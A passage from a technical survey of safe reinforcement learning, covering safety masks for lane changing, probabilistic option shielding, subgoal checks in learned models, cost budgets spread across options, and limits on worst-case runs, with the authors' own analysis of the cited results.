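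Krasowski, Wang and Althoff (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, check each manoeuvre against every position that the other cars could reach, given their physical limits and the traffic rules. Their policy chooses between changing left, changing right and staying in lane. For each manoeuvre, a planner generates possible paths, and a safety layer adds full braking to the end of each one to test whether the car could still stop safely after the manoeuvre. The car never carries out this braking. If no path passes, a cruise controller with its own safety proof keeps the car in its lane at a safe distance from the car ahead for as long as necessary. Once a lane change has begun, the safety layer masks all other actions until the car is almost centred in the new lane.

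The agents learned from 5.1 hours of recorded motorway traffic. In each task, the agent replaced one recorded car and had to drive from that car's starting position to its final one. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff report that agents with the mask caused no collisions in training or testing. These agents also learned faster than agents without the mask, which needed three million training steps. However, the recorded cars couldn't react to the agent, and the no-collision result covers only collisions the agent caused.

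The range of positions another car could reach also grows with the square of the time. A car that can speed up or slow down by 3 m/s² can be up to 6 m from its expected position after 2 seconds, but up to 37.5 m after 5 seconds. A mask that allows for every possible position will therefore accept a short lane change in traffic where it rejects a slow turn. Splitting a manoeuvre into shorter ones with a check in between helps only if the controlled car has a safe action available at each check.

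*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets* (Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff, 2022) extends the method to city streets. Its 63 manoeuvres combine three lane choices, three directions and seven accelerations. The layer checks each manoeuvre with two possible endings, braking to a standstill or accelerating out of the junction and then braking. The second ending is useful for a car that would otherwise stop in the junction. If no manoeuvre passes the next check, the car carries out the ending verified with the previous manoeuvre, much as gatekeeper falls back on its stored plan. The car can therefore also abandon a lane change that has become unsafe. In tests on recorded city traffic, the agent never caused a collision, and the lane-change check helped it reach its goal more often than an agent without the layer.

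### Probabilistic Option Shielding

These masks all depend on an engineer who can describe how the environment may behave. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) instead learns the safety of each option from experience.

The approach builds on an existing method that shields single steps with a short logic program. The program contains the safety rules, for example that an action is unsafe if it moves the agent into a cell with a pedestrian. If a sensor reports a 10% chance of a pedestrian in the next cell, the program calculates that moving there is safe with probability 0.9. This probability, $P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)$, covers only the next step, so it doesn't reflect the danger of speeding towards a green light that may change.

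The safety of an option $o$ started in state $s$ is the expected product of the step probabilities:

$$P(\text{safe} \mid s,o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} P(\text{safe} \mid s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $T$ is the random number of steps the option lasts. The product is the probability that every step of a given run is safe, and the expectation averages over all the runs the option might produce. For the delivery robot in the corridor, option safety is 1 for careful docking, 0.98 for the dash along the stairwell, and $19/27$, about 0.70, for the macro-action "forward, forward, right".

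**The recursion.** After the first step, the option either ends or goes on. If it ends, no further risk counts. If it continues, the remaining risk is the option safety of the next state $s'$. With $\beta_o(s')$ as the probability of ending there,

$$P(\text{safe} \mid s,o) = \mathbb{E}\Big[P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)\,\big(\beta_o(s') + (1-\beta_o(s'))\,P(\text{safe} \mid s',o)\big)\Big]$$

One way to solve this equation is to guess the option safety of every state, put the guesses into the right-hand side, and repeat with the results as new guesses. A guess affects the result only through the term for continuing, so after $k$ rounds the original guesses matter only in runs where the option is still going after $k$ steps. Two sets of guesses can therefore lead to results that differ by at most $P(T > k)$. If the option never lasts more than $N$ steps, the results are identical after $N$ rounds,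 so the equation has exactly one solution and the procedure reaches it in at most $N$ rounds from any starting point.

Without a limit on the option's duration, the recursion may have many solutions. If an option keeps a robot parked forever, every step is safe and the option never ends, so the recursion reduces to $f(s) = f(s)$, which any number satisfies. This is a practical concern for a fallback meant to hold an agent in its terminal safe set indefinitely. The designer can give the fallback a time limit and let the agent start it again, but then the state has to include the time elapsed.

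Ascari and colleagues require a strict limit on how many steps an option can last, which is more than the argument needs. The careful docking option has no such limit, since the robot's wheels could slip any number of times. But it has only a 0.34% chance of lasting more than ten steps, so after ten rounds the results from any two sets of guesses differ by at most 0.34 percentage points, and the difference keeps shrinking with more rounds.

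**Learning the estimates.** The expectation requires the probabilities of the next states, which the agent doesn't know. It therefore keeps an estimate $\hat{P}(\text{safe} \mid s,o)$ for each state and option and corrects it after every step. The target is the right-hand side of the recursion for the step that actually happened:

$$y_t = P(\text{safe} \mid s_t,a_t)\Big[\beta_o(s_{t+1}) + (1-\beta_o(s_{t+1}))\,\hat{P}(\text{safe} \mid s_{t+1},o)\Big]$$

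The new estimate is a weighted average of the old one and this target, where the step size $\alpha$ is the weight of the target:

$$\hat{P}_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\hat{P}_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,y_t$$

For example, suppose a step is safe with probability 0.9, the option continues, and the estimate for the next state is 0.8. The target is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. With a step size $\alpha$ of 0.1, an old estimate of 0.5 becomes 0.522. Estimates that start between 0 and 1 stay in that range. In larger environments, a neural network replaces the table of estimates.

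In its recursion, this critic uses the probability that the option continues in place of the discount factor that the action-level critics in *Recovery RL* and similar methods need. A discount factor can make a collision that is certain to happen in eight steps look like a small risk. Without one, if a collision is certain before the option ends, the option's safety is 0 however far away the collision is.

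An option's safety also doesn't depend on how often the agent chooses it, so the critic can learn from data collected by any policy over options, before or during the task policy's training.

**Using the estimates.** The shield multiplies the probability of each option by its estimated safety and rescales:

$$\Pi^{+}(o \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s,o)\,\Pi(o \mid s)}{\sum_{o'} P(\text{safe} \mid s,o')\,\Pi(o' \mid s)}$$

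If every option is either certainly safe or certainly unsafe, this is the same as masking. When safety is uncertain, a risky option becomes less likely to be chosen but remains available.

### Tests in a simulated city

Ascari and colleagues tested the method in LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a fixed goal. It knows its position and whether it is school time, which a coin toss decides at the start of each run. During school time, pedestrians stand on the shortest route. The agent has four options, each of which takes it to the next intersection in one of the four compass directions.

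The large map has 43 × 43 cells and a military zone that the agent must never enter, so the safe route can be a long detour. The stochastic map has 23 × 23 cells and no military zone, but at each step the agent has to repeat its previous move with probability 0.3, so it can move into a pedestrian even if it tries to stop.

Every method used the same learning algorithm, PPO, for 500,000 steps in each of ten runs. The five baselines were:

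- PPO with single moves and no shield
- PPO with single moves and the one-step shield
- PPO with options and no shield
- PPO with options and a penalty for each violation
- PPO with options and a limit on expected violations, enforced by an adjustable multiplier

The table shows how many fewer violations the option shield had than the baselines. "Pretrained" means the critic learned before the policy did, and "online" means they learned together.

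| Map | Baseline | Pretrained critic | Online critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Options, no shield | near-zero violations | 87% fewer |
| Large | Options, limited violations | near-zero violations | 83% fewer |
| Stochastic | Options, limited violations | 99% fewer | 80% fewer |
| Stochastic | Options, penalty | 99% fewer | 79% fewer |
| Stochastic | Single moves, one-step shield | 98% fewer | 75% fewer |

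On the large map, only the two option baselines in the table consistently solved the task. The others had few violations but never learned to reach the goal. Judging by their scores, successful agents took roughly 100 moves, and a route that long is hard to find by exploring one move at a time when the only reward comes at the end. Options reduce the trip to a few decisions, so part of the benefit comes from the options themselves. The stochastic map gives a fairer comparison with the one-step shield because every method learned a nearly optimal route there.

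That map also shows why checking the next step isn't enough. The logic program treats stopping as always safe, but an agent moving towards a pedestrian in the next cell can choose to stop and still hit the pedestrian with probability 0.3. The option critic learns from such failures and marks the whole trip up that road as unsafe, so the agent avoids it.

The online agents still broke rules while they learned, despite the large percentage reductions. In tuning runs, the baseline with limited violations had about 770 violations on the large map and 77 on the stochastic map, so reductions of 83% and 80% would leave roughly 130 and 15 per run. The pretrained critic did much better, but it had already learned from earlier data about the same map, and collecting that data in a real city would itself be risky.

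### Limits of the safety score

An option's safety score ignores what happens after the option ends. Suppose the car that needs 40 m to stop from 20 m/s is 49 m from an obstacle. The option "hold this speed for one second" breaks no rule while it runs, so its safety score is 1. But it ends 29 m from the obstacle, where braking can no longer prevent a collision. The score is reliable only if options end where the agent can still act safely. This problem rarely shows up in LogiCity, because an agent at an intersection can usually leave in another direction.

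On the stochastic map, a forced repeat of a move can carry over from one option into the next, but the agent observes only its position and the time of day, not its last move. The critic therefore has to average over the ways the agent might have arrived. This average depends on the policy that collected the data, so the claim that data from any policy will do is only approximately true on this map. The good results there suggest that the effect was small.

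Reweighting has a more serious weakness, which is that it always has to choose something. Suppose a policy chooses equally often between two options with safety 0.2 and 0.1. After reweighting, it picks the first with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3, so the chance of a violation is

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \cdot 0.8 + \tfrac{1}{3} \cdot 0.9 \approx 0.83$$

Without the shield, it would have been 0.85. In general, if $\bar{p}$ is the average safety of the policy's choices and $\text{Var}(p)$ the variance, reweighting raises the average to

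$$\bar{p} + \frac{\text{Var}(p)}{\bar{p}}$$

The shield does nothing if all the options are equally dangerous, and if they all have a safety of 0, the formula divides by zero.

Adding a fallback with safety 0.99, which the policy chooses as often as each of the other two options, cuts the chance of a violation after reweighting to 20%. Always using the fallback here would cut it to 1%. The benefit of adding a fallback also depends on what the policy has learned. A fallback earns no task reward, so a policy may learn to choose it only 1% of the time. If the other two options are still equally likely, the chance of a violation after reweighting is then 78%.

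Even when a perfectly safe option exists, reweighting leaves some risk. If the delivery robot chooses with equal probability among careful docking, the dash and the macro-action, it falls down the stairs 10.5% of the time. With reweighting it still falls 8.5% of the time, because the macro-action's safety of 0.70 lowers its probability only slightly. To rule out such choices, a designer could mask every option below a safety threshold, reweight the rest, and use a fallback if nothing is left. Ascari and colleagues don't test this, and none of their four options lets the agent stop and wait.

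The experiments also assumed correct rules and perfect sensors. With imperfect sensors, the product of step probabilities can be misleading, because it treats the steps as independent once the path is known. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a street is closed, and driving down it takes five steps. Each step is safe with probability 0.9, so the product is $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. But the street is either open for all five steps or closed for all five, so the true probability of a safe drive is 0.9. The error is on the cautious side here, but it makes long options look riskier than short ones even when they are equally safe.

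Finally, the designer has to supply the options. In a grid city, it is easy to write four options that each go to the next intersection. In a continuous environment with no obvious intersections, the agent may need to find its own options.

### Testing subgoals in a learned model

*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) presents ITES, a method in which the agent creates its options as it acts. Every 10 or 20 steps, a high-level policy picks a nearby point, called a subgoal, and a low-level policy tries to reach it. Each subgoal therefore defines an option that ends after a fixed number of steps. ITES checks the subgoal and the path to it separately.

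A neural network called the cost model estimates the probability that the point chosen as a subgoal is safe. With this estimate alone, the high-level policy chose safe points that were hard to reach, such as one behind an obstacle. Gorbov and colleagues therefore added an estimate of the total future cost of choosing each subgoal.

The path check uses a world model, a set of neural networks that learn to predict the next state from the current state and action. Starting from the current state, the low-level policy acts inside this model for a random number of steps, and the cost model rates the state it reaches. On average, rating this one state gives the same result as rating every state on the path and taking the mean. The researchers first tried adding up the ratings of all the imagined states, but training became unstable and the agent was less safe.

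That mean is a weaker measure than option safety. Suppose the agent passes through nine imagined states on its way to a subgoal and one of them is certainly dangerous. The mean safety is 89%, but the product of the step probabilities is 0. A policy trained on the mean can accept briefly entering a dangerous state if the rest of the path is good enough.

Both checks in ITES are terms in the loss functions that train the two policies, so they discourage unsafe subgoals and paths without blocking them. After training, no part of the method rejects a bad subgoal before the agent pursues it, so ITES also isn't a shield. Training begins with 30,000 random steps to collect data for the cost model and the world model, during which the agent has no protection.

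Gorbov and colleagues tested ITES on two mazes, which a simulated four-legged robot had to cross without coming too close to the walls, and on a task where a robot arm had to push an object around a forbidden area. Each step in a forbidden area carries a 1-point penalty. The table shows averages over five runs for ITES and for the most successful method that trains a single policy instead of separate high-level and low-level ones. In both mazes, this was a method that gave the agent intermediate targets after it failed.

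| Task | Cost limit | ITES success | ITES cost | Best other success | Its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-shaped maze | 25 | 88% | 15.2 | 38% | 83.6 |
| W-shaped maze | 200 | 35% | 183 | 5% | 154 |
| Pushing an object | 25 | 42% | 12.8 | 5% | 54.7 |

Several of the single-policy methods met the cost limit in the C-shaped maze mainly because the robot stood still, so agents that, like ITES, have a high-level policy are a more informative comparison. These agents succeeded there about as often as ITES, but Gorbov and colleagues report 42% lower cost for ITES. On three simpler navigation tasks, where single-policy methods can learn a good deal, ITES earned the most reward and stayed under the limit of 40, but its lead was smaller.

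An episode in the W-shaped maze lasts at most 500 steps, so a cost of 183 means that the robot spent more than a third of a full-length episode too close to a wall. The limit allows this, but few people would call it safe. In the C-shaped maze, the cost was 15.2 with a spread of ±17.3. If this is a standard deviation over the five runs, at least one run must have broken the limit of 25, because five costs between 0 and 25 with that average can't have a standard deviation that large. The paper's claim that ITES consistently meets the limit is therefore true of the averages but probably not of every run.

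The experiments that removed one part at a time are the most useful for judging options. Without the check on subgoals, the cost in the C-shaped maze rose substantially. Without the imagined paths, the cost varied more between runs, because the robot broke the rules on its way to safe subgoals. When the researchers removed the high-level policy and kept a ten-step imagined check, the agent was much less safe on a navigation task. It couldn't detect danger beyond ten steps, and the researchers couldn't extend the horizon because the world model's predictions would have diverged. Subgoals ten steps away kept each check within the range where the model was accurate.

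## Spreading a cost budget over options

A cost limit usually applies to a whole run, but an agent with options makes many separate choices, each of which may commit it for two steps or for fifty. It therefore needs a rule for how much cost each choice may add. During training, Gorbov and colleagues' ITES estimates the cost of a subgoal and everything that follows it, and compares this estimate with the full limit. In the W-shaped maze, the limit stays at 200 even when the robot has already accumulated a cost of 150, so the robot has no incentive to become more careful as it nears the limit.

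### The budget left at a decision

The cost value of an option has the same form as its reward value:

$$Q_c(s,o) = c(s,o) + \sum_{s'}\sum_{k}\gamma^k P(s',k \mid s,o)\,V_c(s')$$

Here $c(s,o)$ is the expected discounted cost while the option runs, and $V_c(s')$ is the expected cost after it ends. $Q_c$ therefore includes the cost of a collision that becomes unavoidable during the option but happens after it ends, which option safety leaves out.

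If the agent has a budget $d$ for the whole run and chooses an option at time $t$, the budget left is

$$d_t = \frac{d - C_t}{\gamma^t}$$

where $C_t$ is the cost so far, discounted to the start of the run. Suppose the budget is 1, $\gamma = 0.95$, and the agent has spent 0.4 in the first 10 steps. Since $0.95^{10} \approx 0.6$, the budget left is $0.6/0.6$, or about 1.0. The agent seems to have spent nothing, because the original limit counts a cost at step 10 at only 60% of its face value. The remaining 0.6 therefore covers a cost of 1.0 at that point. The budget works like a savings account that pays about 5% interest per step.

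An option's length therefore affects how much of the budget it leaves for the next one. With a budget of 1, an option that costs 0.4 leaves 0.66 if it lasts two steps and 1.0 if it lasts ten.

This growth in the budget is a problem when the costs represent accidents. If a fall costs 1 and the budget is 0.01, after 90 steps without risk the budget has grown to 1.01. The robot could then drive down the stairs on purpose and still meet the constraint. *Threshold UCT* (2024), a search algorithm for problems with a cost limit, uses separate discount factors for reward and cost. The cost discount can be set to 1, in which case the remaining budget is the total minus the amount spent.

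With a cost budget, as with a limit on the risk of a whole run, the agent has to keep track of how much it has used. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this for cost budgets. An option's initiation set under a budget is therefore a set of pairs, each made up of a state and the amount left.

### Searching over options within a budget

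Jamgochian, Buurmeijer and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Hierarchical Monte Carlo Belief-State Planning*, apply the budget rule to robots that don't know exactly where they are. Such a robot keeps a belief, a probability for each state it might be in, and updates the belief with every observation. Their algorithm, Constrained Options Belief Tree Search (COBeTS), plans by simulating possible futures:

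1. From the current belief, it picks an option to try, favouring options that look good or that it has rarely tried.
2. It simulates the option until it ends, and records the reward, the cost and the duration.
3. It passes the remaining budget, adjusted for the duration, to the next option, and continues up to a time limit.
4. It uses the result to improve its estimates of reward and cost for every option along the way.

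While searching, the algorithm ranks options by $Q - \lambda Q_c$ and adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ after each simulation, much as the usual methods for constrained MDPs do during training. When the search ends, it chooses the option with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is within the budget.

Options make the search much smaller. Suppose the robot plans 12 steps ahead and each step has 10 branches (for example, five actions with two possible observations each). The full tree has $10^{12}$ leaves. With options that last four steps, the robot makes only three decisions, and if each decision also has 10 branches, the tree has $10^3$ leaves.

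However, an option that lasts four steps can produce $2^4 = 16$ different sequences of observations. Five options then give 80 branches per decision and $80^3 = 512{,}000$ leaves, still about two million times fewer than $10^{12}$. The option tree would match $10^{12}$ leaves only at 10,000 branches per decision. COBeTS also limits branching by adding new branches at a point in the tree only as it visits that point more often.

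Jamgochian and colleagues tested COBeTS on four simulated problems. In the first, a robot on a line starts near position 2 and must stop within one unit of 0, but it can measure its position well only near a light at 10. Every step above 12 costs 1, and the budget is 0.1. If the robot immediately jumps 10 units towards the light, it lands above 12 with probability one half, for an expected cost of 0.5. Its options include a fast way to the light and a slower one that allows for uncertainty about its position. In the second problem, an operator stores carbon dioxide in rock of unknown shape and must avoid leaks. In the other two, a robot vacuum cleaner must reach a goal without crossing a forbidden area. It finds its position by bumping into walls in one version and by measuring distances with a laser in the other.

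The two baselines also search with a multiplier, but over single actions. The table shows the average reward, with the average cost in brackets.

| Problem | Cost limit | COBeTS | CPFT-DPW | CPOMCPOW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a line | 0.1 | 68.6 (0.027) | 5.9 (0) | −9.2 (0.032) |
| Carbon dioxide storage | 0.000001 | 3.40 (0) | 1.50 (0) | 1.51 (0.00001) |
| Vacuum cleaner with bumper | 0.1 | 5.73 (0.038) | −4.76 (0.036) | −3.76 (0) |
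| Vacuum cleaner with laser | 0.1 | 5.23 (0.020) | −4.57 (0) | −4.55 (0) |

The baselines broke the limit only once, so the main difference is in reward. They couldn't search far enough ahead to find the goal, and the vacuum cleaners wandered until they had lost their score to step penalties. The storage results are averages over only ten runs, and the others over 50 or 100.

When the robot on the line had only options that stayed within the budget, COBeTS met the limit even with very few simulations, while CPFT-DPW needed many. COBeTS also found good plans even when it had far more options than the underlying problem's seven actions, including options made of three random moves.

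### Learned macro-actions without a budget

Engineers wrote all the purposeful options in these experiments by hand, which Jamgochian and colleagues call a significant limitation. *MAGIC* instead learns macro-actions in the narrow sense. A neural network takes the robot's belief and surroundings as input and proposes a set of seven or eight. A planner searches over the set and estimates how well the robot can do with it, and the network learns to propose sets with higher estimates.

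On a two-dimensional version of the line problem, the robot stopped at the goal in 79% of runs with learned macro-actions, 37% with hand-written ones and 5% with a planner that used single actions. A real robot pushed a puck to a target in 97.5% of attempts with learned macro-actions, 58.5% with hand-written ones and 55% with single actions.

In the driving task, a car had to cross a crowded junction. It earned 1 point per metre of progress, and a collision lost it 100 points and ended the run. The car scored 58.6 on average, so near the start of a run, one more percentage point of collision risk lowers the expected score by about 1.6 points. The planner should therefore accept that extra risk to gain two more metres. A cost budget is meant to replace this penalty approach. The results include distance and stalling but no collision rate, so it's hard to tell how safe the driving was.

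The best length for a macro-action depended on the task. Eight steps worked best for finding the goal in the dark, but in traffic the score fell from 58.6 with three steps to 2.1 with eight. *MAGIC* attributes such drops to the difficulty of training long sequences. In traffic, another likely reason is that a car can't react to other drivers until its macro-action ends.

*OptionZero* (2025) learns options while it plays and treats each one as a single branch of its search tree, but it records only reward for that branch and not a separate cost. *Open-loop POMDP Simplification and Safe Skipping of Replanning with Formal Performance Guarantees* (2026) lets a planner ignore observations for part of a plan and bounds the best achievable value. "Safe" in its title refers to limiting lost performance, so the bounds account for accidents only if the reward includes them.

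### What the guarantee asks of each option

Jamgochian and colleagues prove that COBeTS keeps the whole run within its budget if every option respects the budget it receives. An option respects its budget if $Q_c \le d_t$. Multiplying by $\gamma^t$ and adding the cost so far gives

$$C_t + \gamma^t Q_c \le d$$

So at every decision, the cost so far plus the expected cost still to come is at most $d$. At the first decision, $C_t$ is 0 and $Q_c$ includes the cost of all later options, so the condition already requires the expected cost of the whole run to be within the budget. The theorem's assumption is therefore at least as strong as its conclusion.

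The paper's informal description is weaker, requiring only that an option satisfy its budget "while it is in control". An engineer could check this for one option at a time, but it isn't enough. Suppose a robot has to cross ten slopes with an undiscounted cost budget of 1. Each slope has a 10% chance of being wet, which the robot discovers only when it is on the slope, and driving on a wet slope causes damage with a cost of 10. The expected cost of crossing one slope is 1, which is within the budget. If the slope is dry, the robot has incurred no cost, so the next option receives the full budget of 1 again.

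The robot can therefore keep crossing slopes until it meets a wet one or finishes all ten. It meets a wet one with probability $1 - 0.9^{10}$, about 65%, so the expected cost of the whole run is 6.5 against a limit of 1, even though each option stayed within its budget. The formal condition allows the first crossing only if the robot will take no risks on the other slopes. An engineer who writes the crossing option can't guarantee that, because it depends on what the planner chooses later.

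One remedy is to subtract each option's expected cost from the budget when the option starts, and to add nothing back if the actual cost is lower. The budget is then used up after one slope, whatever the weather. Expected costs add up, so the expected total stays within the limit, and the engineer only has to bound each option's expected cost from every state in which it can start. The drawback is that the robot can't use the budget left over when an option costs less than expected.

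### Rare disasters within the budget

Even a correctly enforced limit on expected cost allows a plan that sometimes leads to disaster. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover that has to choose between two tunnels. Tunnel A is rocky with probability one half, and driving over rocks costs 10 in wheel damage. The budget is 5. The rover's sensor is right 80% of the time, so the expected cost of tunnel A is 8 if the sensor reports rocks and 2 if it reports none.

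The average of 8 and 2 is 5, so a plan that enters tunnel A whatever the sensor reports stays within the budget. It also earns the most reward, 12 points in a simplified version of the problem. In half of the runs, however, the rover drives into a tunnel that it believes to be rocky, although the other tunnel is free of rocks. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". The plan meets the budget only because the low cost in the other half of the runs offsets the damage.

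Their solution is to also apply the budget at every later point in the plan, using the same formula for the remaining budget. After the sensor reports rocks, the rover has a remaining budget of 5, so it can't enter tunnel A. The best plan that meets this condition earns 10 points.

Ho and colleagues compared their planner with others on six problems and counted the runs in which the remaining budget became negative. This never happened with their planner, but it happened in 36% to 75% of runs with CGCP, a standard planner that applies the limit only at the start. Their planner's reward was slightly lower than CGCP's on a problem in which a rover collects rock samples (11.77 instead of 11.98) and much lower on the largest problem (6.61 instead of 10.78). Part of the second gap may come from the search rather than the extra safety, since their planner is slower on large problems.

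They also tested a version of CGCP that updates the budget and replans after every step. It still overspent in 14% to 78% of runs on five of the six problems. Each new plan may again carry a risk of reaching a position from which every way forward costs more than the agent has left, and updating the budget doesn't help once the agent is there.

COBeTS applies the limit whenever it chooses an option, so if the options meet the formal condition, it also avoids choices already known to be bad at those points. But it does not check the limit while an option runs. If "drive through tunnel A" is a single option, it passes with an expected cost of 5 and continues even if the sensor reports rocks one step later. An option that turns back when the sensor reports rocks avoids this problem. Jamgochian and colleagues suggest a monitor that stops an option when a violation is imminent, but they point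 out that a safe plan may no longer exist by then.

Their results may include a rare disaster. For the vacuum cleaner with a bumper, they report a cost of 0.038 ± 0.038 over 50 runs. If the second number is a standard error, the two are equal only if a single run accounts for all of the cost. That run would have cost 1.9, or about two steps in the forbidden area. The limit of 0.1 would allow one such run in every 19.

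### Budgets that hold in every run

Recent work on dividing budgets between levels mostly concerns resource budgets. In *Sequential Stochastic Combinatorial Optimization Using Hierarchal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the high-level policy's option is the amount to spend in the current step, and a low-level policy decides what to spend it on. In *Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning* (2026), the agent instead picks a subgoal first and then decides how much of the remaining budget to give it, so a subgoal that takes longer can receive more.

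*Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Multi-Year Asset Management Under Budget Constraints* (2025) describes a method that plans repairs over many years. The high-level policy decides what fraction of the money to spend each year, and the low-level policy chooses repairs through a calculation that keeps their cost within that amount. This guarantees that the plan stays within both the annual and the total budget, which a limit on expected cost can't do.

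Such a guarantee is possible because the price of a repair is known when the agent chooses it, but a robot can't be sure whether a slope will damage its wheels until it crosses. After each step, *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) subtracts the actual cost in steps, tokens and calls to outside services from the budget. This keeps the remaining budget accurate, but it enforces a strict limit only if the agent also refuses any option whose worst-case cost exceeds what is left. On the ten slopes, the worst-case cost is 10 and the budget is 1, so the robot would never set off.

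### Limiting the worst runs

A limit on the average cost of the worst runs is a compromise between these two extremes. Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2023), in *Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an electric car that must not run out of charge on a motorway. The driver wants the chance of being stranded to be small, and a low average cost doesn't ensure that. They therefore limit the conditional value at risk, $\text{CVaR}_\alpha$, which is the average cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs and equals the ordinary expected cost when $\alpha = 1$.

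Suppose a route costs 10 with probability 5% and nothing otherwise. Its expected cost is 0.5, which is within a limit of 1. But half of the worst 10% of runs cost 10, so $\text{CVaR}_{0.1}$ is 5, which exceeds the limit.

Lu and colleagues apply the cost limit in a high-level search instead of giving the low-level policy a budget. Passing down a budget would require the high level to set limits that add up correctly and the low level to perform well under any limit it might receive. They argue that existing methods can't do either. Their low-level policy learns to travel between nearby points without trying to avoid hazards, and also learns the distribution of each trip's cost. The search algorithm builds a path from these trips, adding one only if the path with that trip included stays within the limit. A designer can change the limit without retraining.

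The test maze had two hazardous areas, where each step cost 0, 1 or 2 at random. The cost limit was 10. SORB, the method in the last row, plans in a similar way but ignores cost.

| Limit applies to | Average cost of those runs | Runs that cost more than 10 | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 90% of runs | 8.47 | 16% | 47.8 |
| Worst 50% of runs | 9.20 | 11% | 48.6 |
| Worst 10% of runs | 12.11 | 7% | 48.6 |
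| No limit (SORB) | – | 30.5% | 53.0 |

A stricter limit made high-cost runs rarer and the paths only slightly longer. But the strictest version missed its target, averaging 12.11 instead of 10. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the network's approximate representation of the distribution, which cuts off the long tail. The guarantee that the search never returns a path over the limit therefore holds only for the estimated costs. In a version of the maze with fixed costs, this method nearly always reached the goal, while two standard methods that limit cost with a single policy almost never did.

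The search also treats the costs of different trips as independent when it adds them up, which was correct in the maze but often isn't. Suppose a path has two trips, and each has a 10% chance of costing 5. If the costs are independent, both trips incur the cost in 1% of runs and exactly one does in 18%, so the worst 10% of runs cost 5.5 on average. If a wet floor causes both costs, they occur together, and the worst 10% of runs all cost 10. The expected cost is 1 in both cases, but if the average cost of the worst 10% of runs were limited to 6, the search would accept the path even when the wet floor puts it over the limit.

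## Training options to avoid uncertain outcomes

In Lu and colleagues' maze, the low-level policy ignored hazards, and a search over its trips avoided them. An option can also learn to be cautious itself, which matters when no higher level checks its choices. Researchers have tried penalising unpredictable results, training for the worst plausible model of the environment, and limiting the average loss over the worst runs.

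### Learning options and their endings

Much of this work builds on *The Option-Critic Architecture* (2016), by Bacon, Harb and Precup. Their method learns the intra-option policies, termination conditions and policy over options together from the ordinary reward, without specified subgoals.

Let $Q(s,o)$ be the value of continuing option $o$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ the value of choosing an option again there. In each state that the option reaches, the algorithm adjusts the option's probability $\beta_o(s)$ of ending in proportion to the difference between the two. If continuing is worth 12 points and choosing again is worth 10, the option becomes less likely to end there. Inside the option, an action becomes more likely if its value $Q(s,o,a)$ exceeds $Q(s,o)$.

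An option therefore ends when something more rewarding is available, even if the agent is not in a safe place to stop. As *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) notes, options trained only for return also tend to disappear, because single actions can solve any MDP optimally. The usual remedy is a deliberation cost, a margin by which a new option must beat the current one. Option-critic is still used, for example in *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), which applies it to neural networks made up of specialised sub-networks.

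### Penalising surprise

*Safe Option-Critic* (Jain, Khetarpal and Precup, 2018) adds a penalty for unpredictability. A journal version, *Safe option-critic* (2021), keeps the algorithm and changes some of the experiments. Both define safe behaviour as avoiding states where actions have uncertain outcomes.

The measure of uncertainty is the temporal-difference error, the gap between what a step turned out to be worth and what the agent expected:

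$$\delta = r + \gamma\, U(s',o) - Q(s,o,a)$$

Here $U(s',o)$ is the value of arriving in $s'$ while running $o$, which allows for the chance that the option ends there. Once the agent's estimates are accurate, $\delta$ averages zero, so the average of $\delta^2$ is its variance. Jain and colleagues call the negative of this variance controllability, and maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,Q(s_0,o_0) - \psi\,\mathbb{E}[\delta^2 \mid s_0,o_0]\,\big]$$

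where $s_0$ and $o_0$ are the initial state and option and $\psi$ is the weight of the penalty. The gradient for the intra-option policies gains one term:

$$-\psi \sum_a \frac{\partial \pi_{o_0}(a \mid s_0)}{\partial \theta}\, \delta(s_0,o_0,a)^2$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policies' parameters. This term makes an initial action less likely if its result tends to differ from what the agent expected, in either direction. The update for termination stays the same. Jain and colleagues interpret this as each option taking care of its own safety, so that the policy over options only has to maximise reward.

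The division of labour has the same gap as option safety, because a perfectly predictable option can still leave a car too close to an obstacle to stop.

The penalty also covers only the first step. If the value estimates are exact, the variance of the whole return is the sum of the expected $\delta^2$ at every step, with step $t$ weighted by $\gamma^{2t}$. A robot that starts five steps from a patch of ice has a predictable first step, so it receives no penalty for the ice. Jain and colleagues leave extending the penalty to the whole path for future work.

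The derivation has a smaller problem. The journal version defines $\delta$ with an average over next states, which leaves only the randomness of the reward. The algorithm instead uses the next state that occurred, so its $\delta$ also includes random transitions such as slips and falls. With that $\delta$, the terms that cancel in the proof don't generally cancel, and one of them concerns termination. An option could make its results more predictable by ending somewhere else, but the algorithm doesn't train it to do so.

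### Tests in grids and games

The main test was a grid of four rooms in which one hallway was frozen. Reaching the goal earned 50 points and ordinary cells earned 0. In the journal version, a frozen cell earned a random reward with mean 0 and standard deviation 15, and one move in five went in a random direction. Frozen and ordinary cells had the same average reward, so an agent that maximises expected reward had no reason to avoid the ice.

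A step onto the ice has a variance of 225, so with the best weight, 0.1, the penalty for starting with such a step is 22.5 points. Each extra step reduces the goal's value by only about 1%, so a long detour is worth it. Over 50 training runs, the agents with the penalty had a smaller spread of returns and mostly took the hallway away from the ice, while ordinary option-critic agents used both hallways about equally. Every run started in a random cell, often next to the ice, which probably hides the weakness of penalizing only the first step.

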